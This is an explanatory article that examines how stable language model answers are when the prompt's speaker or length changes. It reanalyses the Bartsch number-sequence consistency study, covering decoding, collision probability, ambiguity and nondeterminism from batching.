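# How stable language model answers are when the prompt's speaker or length changes

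## What it means for a model to give the same answer

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Everything in the input can affect the output, so a model may answer a question differently when the person asking appears to be a professor rather than a schoolchild, or when three pages of unrelated text come before the question. Researchers study how often this happens under the name *consistency*. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested changes of speaker and length on OpenAI's models of the time, using short number sequences, and reported that neither change affected consistency much.

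Most people who rely on a model's answers assume this kind of stability without checking. A patient who asks about two drugs sees one answer and cannot know that another patient, who introduced herself differently, got the opposite one. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), names medicine, law and finance as areas where conflicting answers do harm, though it acknowledges that some variety helps with brainstorming. Explanations depend on consistency too. If a model's explanation in one conversation is that a sequence grows by four each time, but its continuation of the same sequence in another conversation breaks that rule, the explanation does not predict what the model does. *Cross-context consistency* is agreement between separate conversations, where the model has no access to its other answer.

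### From probabilities to an answer

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question back and 0.019 for refusing.

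*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so in the toy case the system looks up the order on every run. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request leads to a lookup in about 64 runs out of 100. The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The lookup has a probability of 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.453 at 2.0. "Temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding.

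Greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token at each step, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 print the same word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to greedy tests because they reduce a whole distribution to a single output. Bartsch and colleagues chose greedy decoding deliberately, as a best case, to test whether a model is capable of consistency under favourable decoding. This question is fair but narrow, since people rarely decode greedily in practice, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes. But sampling at high temperatures picks tokens that would normally be unlikely, and Novikova and colleagues warn that this can make a model look less consistent than it is.

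### How often two runs agree

An answer usually takes more than one token, and many different texts can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that give it. If a model answers a yes-or-no question "no" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.3, two independent runs both give "no" with probability 0.49 and both give "yes" with probability 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. Under greedy decoding, the two runs agree with probability 1.0.

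In general, for K possible answers with probabilities p₁ to p_K:

P(two runs agree) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this sum the *collision probability* and gives its minimum as 1/K, which occurs when all K answers are equally likely. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random, with equal probability, therefore still repeats its earlier answer half the time. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) shows that the sum of squares cannot exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so a model that gives its most likely answer with probability 0.7 can score at most 0.7.

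For the customer-service case, the formula gives an agreement of 0.76 at temperature 0.5, 0.47 at temperature 1 and 0.32 at temperature 2. The model is the same in all three cases, so a consistency figure means little without the decoding setting.

The same reasoning applies to two different prompts. If the first gives the answers probabilities p and the second gives them probabilities q, one sampled answer to each will match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Kq_K. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a change of speaker lowers the probability of "no" from 0.7 to 0.55. Greedy decoding gives "no" both times, but sampled answers to the two prompts match with probability 0.52, compared with 0.58 for two sampled answers to the original prompt. If the change instead lowers the probability of "no" from 0.51 to 0.49, greedy decoding shows a *flip*, meaning a change of answer on one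 question between two versions of the prompt, even though the probabilities have barely moved. A greedy test can therefore miss a real shift in the probabilities or exaggerate a trivial one.

Agreement is even lower on problems with several steps. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* treats a problem as a chain of independent steps in which two attempts reach the same final answer only if they agree at every step. The probabilities of agreeing at each step multiply. If each is 0.58, two attempts at a three-step problem agree about 20% of the time.

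### Consistent is not the same as correct

*Answer consistency* is how often a model gives the same or compatible answers to a question across prompts that differ only in a feature that should not matter. Novikova and colleagues complain that the field has not settled on a definition. Some researchers measure consistency by running the same prompt many times, whereas the definition above involves changing the prompt.

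The definition does not require the answers to be correct. A model that answers "A" to every multiple-choice question is perfectly consistent but useless. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small model for judging whether two sentences mean the same, which labelled every pair "equivalent" and so scored 100% on consistency. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case from a clinical test, in which Google's Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on every dataset (0.845 to 0.888) and the lowest accuracy (33.0% to 43.5%).

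Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured the relation for two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They took financial questions, many from professional exams, and altered each in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options or inserting irrelevant text. They counted an answer as steady if its agreement score was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

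| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| Unsteady answers | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct, since inconsistent answers were far more likely to be wrong. But consistent answers were so common that they included 60% of all the errors.

Accuracy can't replace a consistency test either. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions, with greedy decoding. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average moved less because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out.

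If a question has only one right answer, a model that always answers correctly also answers consistently. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a gain in consistency may therefore be only a gain in accuracy, and separates the two by comparing only cases with the same pattern of right and wrong answers. Another way to separate them is to use questions with several right answers. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to add four, but with 15 under a rule that operates on binary digits. Either answer is correct, so correctness can't explain why a model's answer agrees with its explanation. Bartsch and colleagues built their test on ambiguous sequences like this one.

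The term "self-consistency" in their title causes a good deal of confusion. Bartsch and colleagues use it to mean agreement across contexts, but much of the literature uses it for a method of getting better answers. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which samples several answers to one question and returns the most common. The method assumes that right answers coincide while wrong ones scatter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether wrong answers scatter, using Qwen3, an open model whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem coincided with probability 0.38 in the smaller version without reasoning and 0.51 with it. Reasoning raised this probability in all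 ten comparisons. The most common answer can therefore be wrong. Voting also hides the disagreement that a consistency test is meant to measure. If a model answers "no" with probability 0.7, the majority answer over enough runs will be "no" nearly every time.

### Four meanings of "speaker"

It was reasonable to expect a change of speaker to change the answer, because a model's basic training consists of predicting the next token in a huge body of text written by many people who disagree with one another. A post by someone who thinks NASA staged the Moon landings continues differently from an encyclopedia entry on Apollo 11, even after a sentence that appears in both. Clues about who is speaking therefore help with prediction, and a model that predicts well should respond to them. Bartsch and colleagues start from the premise that models learn to express the conflicting beliefs of different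 groups. On that view, two conversations with different clues should produce the answers of two different people, which need not match.

Developers train their models further after this stage, using human feedback among other things, and this may make the answers more like those of a single speaker. Bartsch and colleagues suspected that it did, but they could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about how it trained its models.

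"Speaker" can mean four things, and experiments on one provide little evidence about the others. The examples below all use the question of whether 91 is prime, which has a fixed answer (no, because 91 = 7 × 13).

| What changes | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Who asks (an *asker persona*) | "I teach mathematics at a university. Is 91 a prime number?" |
| Who is said to hold an answer (*source attribution*) | "My teacher says that 91 is prime. Is 91 a prime number?" |
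| Whom the model should speak as (a *role prompt*) | "You are an expert in mathematics. Is 91 a prime number?" |
| Which role in the chat carries the text | "Is 91 a prime number?", sent once as the system message and once as the user's message |

*Speaker framing* covers the first three rows: any wording that says who asks, who holds a view, or whom the model should speak as.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-person personas, which describe the user, from role prompts, which describe the model. In one example, a user asks where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer in the study of biological rhythms, studied medicine. The user might be a pupil with a science-fair project or a historian with several books on the subject. They argue that the wording and difficulty of the reply can reasonably vary with the user, but that it should always name the same university.

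Source attribution is less clear-cut because it adds information that could count as evidence. A teacher's word shouldn't change the answer to a simple division, but it may be the best information in the prompt on a question about last week's staff meeting. With a role prompt, the answer can change simply because the model is following the instruction. A model told to speak as a medieval astronomer should put the Earth at the centre. A milder role, such as "You are an expert in math" in *Principled Personas* (2025), doesn't justify a different answer.

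A chat system assigns each piece of text a role, marking it as a system message, a user message or the model's own output. The system message usually comes from the company that runs the application. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes it as having the highest privilege, followed by user messages and then model outputs. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of "provide healthy recipes" as a system prompt and "What should I cook?" as a user prompt. Moving an instruction from one role to another changes its authority, so the reply may rightly change too, but the answer to a plain arithmetic question should be the same in any role.

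### Three meanings of "length"

A prompt can get longer because the problem has more items in it, as when "What comes next: 7, 11?" becomes "What comes next: 7, 11, 15, 19?" In the number-sequence test, *sequence length* means the number of integers shown, from two to four. The extra integers add only a few tokens, but they provide information about the rule. After 7, 11, 15, both of the rules mentioned earlier are still possible, and a fourth number, 19, rules one out. The longer prompt is therefore an easier question, or at least a different one, so a changed answer is not necessarily a fault.

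*Padding* is text that lengthens the input without changing the question or the information needed to answer it, as in "[Two pages on the history of bridges.] Is 91 a prime number?" It can add thousands of tokens to the *input length*, the total number of tokens in the prompt, without changing the correct answer. Padding is the best way to test the effect of length alone, provided that the added text is irrelevant.

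The input also grows as a conversation goes on, because the system normally gives the model the earlier messages along with the new one. For example, the thirtieth message might be "Thanks, the recipe worked. Is 91 a prime number?" Unlike unrelated padding, such as two pages about bridges, the earlier messages contain the model's own answers and anything the user has revealed about himself. If the model's answer differs from the one it gives in a new conversation, the cause could be the amount of text, or it could be a change of speaker, such as a remark in the fourth message that the user is a mathematician.

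## The number-sequence test and its speaker and length checks

The claim that changing a prompt's speaker or length has little effect on consistency comes from one conference paper, published in December 2023. Bartsch and colleagues showed OpenAI models short sequences of integers, asked for the next number in one conversation and the underlying rule in another, and checked whether the two answers were consistent. They then repeated the test with the speaker or the length of the prompt changed. The main result is solid within its scope, but the evidence from these two checks is much weaker than the abstract suggests, and some of it suggests the opposite.

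### How the test works

The sequences come from eight templates. Each template is a formula in which x is the position in the sequence and the constants a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 4. The examples below run from x = 1 to x = 4.

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a·x + b | 4x + 3 gives 7, 11, 15, 19 |
| Geometric | (a·x)·b | (2x)·3 gives 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| Exponential | (a·x) to the power b | (2x)² gives 4, 16, 36, 64 |
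| Power | a to the power b·x | 3 to the power x gives 3, 9, 27, 81 |
| Bitwise OR | (a·x) OR b | (3x) OR 3 gives 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| Modular | remainder of a·x after division by b + 1 | 2x divided by 5 leaves 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Indexing | whole numbers that a + 1 and b + 1 do not both divide | skipping multiples of 4 gives 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Recursive | f(0) = 1, then f(x) = a·x·f(x−1) + b | a = 3 and b = 0 give 3, 18, 162, 1944 |

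Bitwise OR, written as |, compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. For example, 9 is 1001 in binary and 3 is 0011, so 9 | 3 is 1011, which is 11. For x from 2 to 5, 3x is 6, 9, 12 and 15, and 3x | 3 is 7, 11, 15 and 15. The final 15 stays the same because it is 1111 in binary and has no zeros to change. The sequence 7, 11, 15 therefore continues with 15 under this rule and with 19 under 4x + 3. The prompt includes a warning that a sequence may start at any value of x, so both rules are valid.

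Bartsch and colleagues call a sequence ambiguous when two of their rules produce it but give different next numbers. Formulas that always give the same next number, such as 4x + 0 and (2x)·2, don't make a sequence ambiguous. A computer search over 197 filled-in formulas found the ambiguous sequences, but it is hard to tell how many there were because the paper reports 57 in one place and, in another, 196 with two integers, 76 with three and 140 with four.

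A system message lists all eight templates, so the model could in principle infer that several rules might fit. The completion prompt contains eight solved examples, and the model has to give the next number. The explanation prompt contains its own solved examples, and the model has to give a rule in Python, such as "lambda x: (4 * x) + 3". The model gets the two prompts in separate conversations, with greedy decoding. A pair of answers counts as consistent if the model's rule generates both the integers in the prompt and the next number the model gave in the other conversation.

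Here is how the scoring treats some possible answers to 7, 11, 15:

| Next number | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4x + 3 | Consistent |
| 15 | (3x) OR 3 | Consistent |
| 19 | (3x) OR 3 | Inconsistent, although each answer is right |
| 19 | 5x + 2 | Inconsistent, because the rule gives 7, 12, 17 |

The last two rows show different kinds of failure. In one, the model settles on different rules in the two conversations, which the test is meant to detect. In the other, the model is simply bad at finding rules.

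### What the headline figures show

The consistency figures below are averages over sequences of two, three and four integers. The accuracy figures come from a separate test on unambiguous sequences.

| Model | Consistent | Random baseline | Right next number | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% | 66.0% | 31.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| gpt-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% | 78.6% | 59.1% |

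Bartsch and colleagues also tried davinci, an older model, but dropped it after it found the right rule only 6% of the time.

A consistent pair needs a rule that works, yet gpt-4 is consistent on 82% of sequences and finds the right rule on only 59%. This is probably because only the exact formula that had produced the sequence counted as correct in the accuracy test. An answer of (2x)·2 for 4x + 0 would be marked wrong there but would pass the consistency test.

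The random baseline is the expected consistency of a model that has the same accuracy but chooses uniformly at random among the valid answers. All three models beat it by a factor of five or more. This rules out uniform random choice, but models don't choose uniformly. Suppose a model's next number follows the simpler of two rules on 90% of sequences, and its explanation independently follows the simpler rule on 90%. The answers will match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sequences. A general tendency towards simple rules is therefore enough to produce a score like gpt-4's.

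This matters because the test began as a test of introspection. The arithmetic above shows that a model can be consistent on ambiguous questions without modeling itself, contrary to the argument in *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, the same team's slides from when the work was in progress. Two strangers who both find "add four" more natural than a bitwise operation will agree about 7, 11, 15 without knowing anything about each other.

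The model also has no record of its earlier choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. This instruction produced no choice, because every run had the same transcript and so left the model in the same state. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the context, the model gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. When they sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, the model's later preference followed it about 99% of the time. In the number-sequence test, the explanation prompt contains no trace of the completion, so any agreement between the two answers must come from the model's standing tendencies or from the text that the prompts share.

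#### Judging their own consistency

Bartsch and colleagues also asked each model whether its own answers were consistent. They report that models tended to call inconsistent answers consistent, except for gpt-4, which greatly underestimated its consistency. They conclude that the models' estimates of their own consistency are badly calibrated.

The figures in *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency* look less bad. Precision here is the share of pairs the model called consistent that really were. Recall is the share of truly consistent pairs that the model recognised.

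| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 37.1% | 96.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| gpt-4 | 97.4% | 82.2% |

On these numbers, davinci accepted nearly everything, gpt-3.5-turbo judged rather well, and gpt-4 wrongly rejected about 18% of its consistent pairs. The slides show unfinished work and may cover different sequences, so they don't overturn the published result, but they suggest that "uncalibrated" is too strong for the middle two models.

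The prompt is also an odd way to test self-knowledge. It shows a sequence and a function and asks for a Y or N on whether they are consistent, without mentioning that the model supplied the last number and the function. A model that fails this test may just be miscalculating the function's values.

### The speaker check

The speaker check was sensible because, if a model can imitate many people, its consistency might come from the character it adopts by default, and a different prompt might bring out a less consistent one. Bartsch and colleagues report that they split the instruction into two parts, the task and the speaker to imitate, and varied each separately.

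The task part of the prompt had three versions. The first asked for the most likely rule or next number. The second told the model that it would face the other question separately and asked for an answer that would match. The third told the model to choose at random if several answers fitted. The wording made little difference to consistency, although one would expect the request for matching answers to raise it and the request for random choice to lower it.

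This is weaker evidence than it looks because greedy decoding can hide a shift in the probabilities. An instruction to choose randomly could lower the probability of 19 from 0.9 to 0.55, and the model would still output 19.

Bartsch and colleagues published no results for changes of speaker, although their abstract lists these among the checks that the models passed. The appendix prints the task prompts in full but contains no speaker prompts. The results table has columns for the model, the number base and the sequence length, but not for the speaker. The caption of the relevant plot mentions a "role prompt", but the legend lists only the three task prompts for each of two models. In the conclusion, they say they varied the task prompt, the number base and the sequence length, but don't mention the speaker.

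The three missing prompts appear in *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*: answer as GPT-3 would, answer as GPT-1 would, and answer as a smart human would. According to the slides, the team had "yet to find" a task or role prompt that meaningfully changed consistency, and the results were "pretty early". The slides give no numbers, and their final summary lists the effect of prompting as work in progress. The abstract's claim about speakers may rest on better data, but the paper doesn't include that data.

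These are all role prompts, so even a well-documented null result would cover only one of the four meanings of "speaker", leaving out asker personas, source attribution and the chat role that carries the text. In Bartsch and colleagues' fuller description and in the slides, the model imitates a speaker. At one point they instead describe prompting the model as if different speakers had generated the sequences, which would be closer to source attribution.

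The roles are also strange choices. GPT-1 was the first and weakest model in OpenAI's GPT series, and a faithful imitation of it would presumably get most sequences wrong, so its consistency should drop sharply. If consistency stayed level, the simplest explanation is that the model ignored the role. Accuracy figures for each role would help settle this, but the slides don't include any.

More importantly, a steady score can't show that a model gives the same answer whichever speaker it is told to answer as, because the score compares a rule and a next number given under the same instruction. Suppose a model told to answer as a smart human continues 7, 11, 15 with 19 and gives the rule 4x + 3. Told to answer as GPT-3, it continues with 15 and gives the rule (3x) OR 3. Both pairs are consistent, so the score is 100% for each speaker even though the answer changed.

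Finding that out requires comparing answers to the same question across prompts. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the distribution of a model's answers to a task moves after adding context that has no bearing on the correct answer. The model in the example above would do badly on this measure.

### The length check

For each condition of the length check, Bartsch and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the rule was correct or incorrect, and consistent or inconsistent with the next number. A rule is correct if it generates the integers in the prompt. For gpt-3.5-turbo with two integers in ordinary base 10, for example, 38% of pairs were correct and consistent, 16% correct but inconsistent, and 2% incorrect but consistent. The rule was therefore consistent in 40% of all pairs, and in 70% (38 out of 54) of the pairs with a correct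 rule.

The same calculation for every condition gives this table:

| Model | Base | Integers shown | Correct rule | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, correct rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 10 | 4 | 72% | 72% | 97% |
| gpt-4 | 10 | 2 | 91% | 88% | 97% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 4 | 69% | 67% | 94% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 2 | 54% | 40% | 70% |
| gpt-4 | 2 | 4 | 27% | 25% | 85% |
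| gpt-4 | 2 | 2 | 34% | 19% | 56% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 2 | 12% | 11% | 75% |

In base 10, the claim holds for one model and fails for the other. Going from four integers to two raised gpt-4's total consistency from 72% to 88% but lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's from 67% to 40%. The authors don't state how many sequences the table covers. If the counts are the 140 and 196 they give for their main test, the drop for gpt-3.5-turbo is about five times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

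#### Why total consistency is misleading

Total consistency depends heavily on how often the model finds a correct rule. An incorrect rule can match the next number only by chance, and such pairs never make up more than 2% of the total. A model that finds a correct rule 27% of the time, as gpt-4 does with four integers in base 2, can therefore hardly score above 29%, however stable its choices are.

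This tie explains much of what Bartsch and colleagues found when they switched to base 2 to make the task harder for the same models. In base 2, 7, 11, 15 becomes 0b111, 0b1011, 0b1111. They report a very strong correlation between correct explanations and consistency, and describe the trend as robust across bases. But the scoring would produce a strong correlation even if the models had no special tendency to agree with themselves. Consistency fell from 72% to 25% for gpt-4 with four integers and from 88% to 19% with two. *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency* states this more directly, reporting that both correctness and consistency fell significantly.

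Counting only correct rules removes most of the problem. In base 10, gpt-4 is then 97% consistent at both lengths, while gpt-3.5-turbo drops from 94% to 70%. In base 2, gpt-4 drops from 85% to 56%. gpt-3.5-turbo drops from 85% to 75% in base 2, but this means little because so few of its rules were correct.

The published figures don't separate arithmetic slips from real changes of rule. If a model gives 4x + 3 as the rule for 7, 11, 15 but continues the sequence with 18, the table counts this as a correct rule with an inconsistent next number. The model may have used the same rule both times and added wrongly.

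#### Fewer integers leave more rules open

Any rule that produces four given integers also produces the first two, so cutting the sequence short can only add to the list of rules that fit. The sequence 2, 4 can continue in at least four ways under the templates:

- 6, if the rule is 2x
- 8, if the rule is 2 to the power x
- 5, if the rule lists the whole numbers that 3 doesn't divide
- 1, if the rule is the remainder of 2x after division by 5

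Adding a third integer, 6, leaves only the rule 2x and its equivalents, so the next number must be 8. If a model chose independently and with equal probability among the four continuations of 2, 4, its choices in two conversations would agree 25% of the time, whereas they would always agree for 2, 4, 6. For this reason alone, consistency should be lower on shorter sequences.

Greater ambiguity may also make a question harder because models have more trouble learning a next-token distribution that spreads over many tokens, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. In their simplified model, the number of contexts whose next-token distributions a network can store is proportional to h·d/k, where h is the size of the network's internal representation of a context, d is the vocabulary size, and k is the number of equally likely next tokens.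 A context with four possible next tokens therefore takes about four times as much capacity as a context with one. If gpt-4 had more capacity than gpt-3.5-turbo, this might help explain why gpt-3.5-turbo struggled with two integers while gpt-4 did not. But OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, and Zucchet and colleagues studied how well models learn probabilities, not whether two answers agree.

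More open rules also make it easier to find one that works, which is consistent with the rise in gpt-4's share of correct rules from 72% to 91%, but not with the fall in gpt-3.5-turbo's share from 69% to 54%. The authors don't discuss this difference.

The length check did not test the effect of input length, because the list of templates and the solved examples already take up several hundred tokens and two more integers barely lengthen the prompt.

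#### The appendix doesn't match the main test

The length figures are also hard to reconcile with the main test. There, gpt-3.5-turbo had an average consistency of 74.7% over sequences of two, three and four integers. In the appendix, it has 40% with two integers and 67% with four, so consistency with three would have to be 117% for the three lengths to average 74.7%. Since consistency can't exceed 100%, the model must have averaged at least 62% over the other two lengths in the main test, compared with 53.5% in the appendix.

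Something about the altered experiments lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's consistency, and the prompts are an obvious possible cause. Besides changing the task, Bartsch and colleagues' printed alternative prompts leave out the warning that a sequence may start anywhere, and the explanation versions include an instruction to assume that it starts at x = 0. Under that convention, (3x) OR 3 gives 3, 3, 7 and no longer explains 7, 11, 15. The completion versions don't mention the convention, so a model could reasonably continue the sequence with 15 and then be unable to give the matching rule when asked for an explanation. The sequences or the scoring may also have changed. Whatever the cause, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that consistency is robust to changes in the experiment.

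### What remains of the claim

With greedy decoding, these three models gave a rule and a next number that matched far more often than they would have by choosing at random among valid answers. The length result holds only in a narrow form. Once gpt-4 had found a correct rule, it was about equally consistent with two and four integers in base 10, but the result is false for gpt-3.5-turbo. No published data supports the speaker result. Neither check measured whether the answer to a question stays the same when the prompt changes.

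Consistency rose from text-davinci-003 to gpt-4 in these data, but better rule-finding alone would produce a rise, and three models from one company are a small sample. Bartsch and colleagues also infer that consistency emerges without specific training, though they concede in their limitations that they can't know this, since OpenAI might have trained its models for it. Developers could do so with the method in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which samples a model's description of its own behaviour separately from the behaviour itself and rewards the model when the two agree. If a developer used such a method, a high score on the number-sequence test would not be evidence that consistency emerges without specific training.

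The study also has smaller limits. The authors couldn't guarantee identical outputs on repeated runs through OpenAI's interface, even at temperature zero, and they drew the solved examples in the prompts at random, so they averaged their results over several runs. They also note that number sequences are an idealised domain and that the results may not carry over to ordinary language.

### Later tests on ambiguous questions

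In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in ordinary language. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, using 49 names. Each name, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon or Disney, refers both to a company and to something else. They kept only names for which every model could describe both meanings on request, so the failures couldn't be due to a model not knowing one of the meanings.

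To find out which meaning each model favoured, the researchers asked it to group lists of the ambiguous names by what they had in common. They then asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as "Provide the founding year of Apple". Fruit has no founding year, so the right reading is clear. This makes the task easier than continuing 7, 11, 15, where two answers are equally good. The table shows how often, on average, the models used the correct reading.

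| Correct reading is the one the model... | Name alone | With the type stated ("company Apple") |
|---|---|---|
| ...favours | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| ...doesn't favour | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The overall average was 85.3%. Many errors came from names with one very famous meaning. When asked for the gender of Amazon, Mixtral (an open model from the French company Mistral) replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender. The company's Wikipedia page has had more than 38 million views, and the researchers found that popularity on Wikipedia strongly predicted which reading a model preferred. A standing preference like this can make two separate answers agree without any introspection, and here it also makes them wrong.

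Finally, Sedova and colleagues asked each model yes-or-no questions based on its own answers. If a model had given 5 December 1901 as Disney's date of birth, they asked it whether a person called Disney was born on that date. No model confirmed all of its answers. Llama 3 did best, confirming over 80%, while Mistral's smaller model failed to confirm over 30% of its answers for preferred readings and 60% for the others. When the researchers asked for reasons, GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on that date, then gave the same date as the correct one.

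This resembles gpt-4's tendency to reject its own consistent answers in the number-sequence test. In both cases, a model gives an answer but doesn't endorse it when the question takes another form. But producing a date and judging one are different tasks, so the change of form is a confound. A model that leans towards "no" will contradict itself even if its knowledge is stable. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain because they come from only 49 names.

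#### Consistency from seeing only one reading

Several papers from 2026 suggest that models are often consistent on ambiguous questions because they settle on a single reading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that removing details from the descriptions of programming tasks made models' programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. Yet on MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems, 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague tasks still produced ten programs whose behavior the researchers couldn't tell apart, depending on the model and version of the test. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions in ordinary language. Google's Gemma 3 appeared less uncertain about ambiguous questions than about questions it got wrong, and the models in the study almost never asked what the user meant.

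A high consistency score can therefore have two causes. The model may be able to produce several answers and keep choosing the same one, or it may be able to produce only one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) bases its definitions on this difference. It calls the number of correct answers to a question the question's "world ambiguity" and separately counts how many of those answers a particular model produces. If a model can produce only 19 after 7, 11, 15, the sequence isn't ambiguous for that model, and its consistency doesn't show that it can keep to one answer among several. A stricter number-sequence test would use only sequences for which the model can produce at least two correct answers.

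Bartsch and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave noticeable probability to correct alternatives that it didn't output. But when they asked models to list up to five possible answers, the best model listed only 41% of the valid next numbers and 49% of the valid rules. The models rarely listed wrong answers.

Models can also fail to mention an ambiguity that they recognise when asked about it. In the study of 49 names, all six models could describe both meanings of a name, but only Llama 3 acknowledged every time that the name could mean something else. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when told to judge it, but then answer the same question without mentioning the ambiguity. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt, without changing the question, made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question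 was ambiguous.

#### Separating ambiguity from instability

The number-sequence test doesn't show whether two answers differ because the model chose different rules or because it made a mistake. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate these causes. The researchers took questions with at least two valid interpretations, gave the model up to three interpretations of each question, one at a time, and sampled three answers to each interpretation. If answers vary under the same interpretation, the model is unstable. Any further variation between interpretations comes from the question's ambiguity.

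The same design would work for number sequences. One could tell the model that the rule behind 7, 11, 15 is (3x) OR 3 and ask several times for the next number. Any answer other than 15 would be a mistake rather than a different choice of rule. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it fitted the interpretation they had given the model, so a model that answered 19 under every rule would give perfectly repeatable answers but still fail.

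*What Did They Mean?* (2026) is the later study closest to a speaker check on ambiguous questions. It tested GPT, Claude and Gemini on ambiguous social situations from four areas, including early romance and office hierarchies, and varied the narrator's perspective. The models overwhelmingly settled on one interpretation instead of leaving the matter open, and different models could choose conflicting interpretations with equal confidence. The study covers 72 responses, or six per model in each area if divided evenly. That is enough to show a common tendency, but too few to measure how often a change of narrator changes the interpretation.

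## Telling a changed answer from random variation

Suppose an experiment records a model telling a mathematician that 91 is not prime and telling a schoolchild that it is. The speaker may have changed the answer, but the model might also have answered differently if the mathematician had asked again. Or the model may have given both people the same answer in different formats, and the scoring program scored one of them incorrectly. A researcher has to rule out both alternatives before attributing the difference to the speaker or, in a test of prompt length, to the length.

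### Why greedy decoding still varies

*Baseline variation* is how often the answer changes when a researcher runs the identical prompt again. It often persists under greedy decoding, which should reduce it to zero. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts. The texts matched for the first 102 tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test also varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

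The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In the blog post's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 when it is added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's score for each token comes from many additions, and doing them in a different order can change the score's last digits.

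The order of addition changes mostly because of other users' traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may choose a different order for a different batch size. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different scores, because the request lands in a different batch each time. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Thinking Machines says the usual computation rarely contains a step where the order in which parallel processors finish matters. It therefore rejects the common explanation that the scores differ because processors finish in an unpredictable order.

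*Mixture-of-experts* models, such as Qwen3-235B, may have a further source of variation. They pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny difference in the scores used to choose those sub-networks can send the token to a different one.

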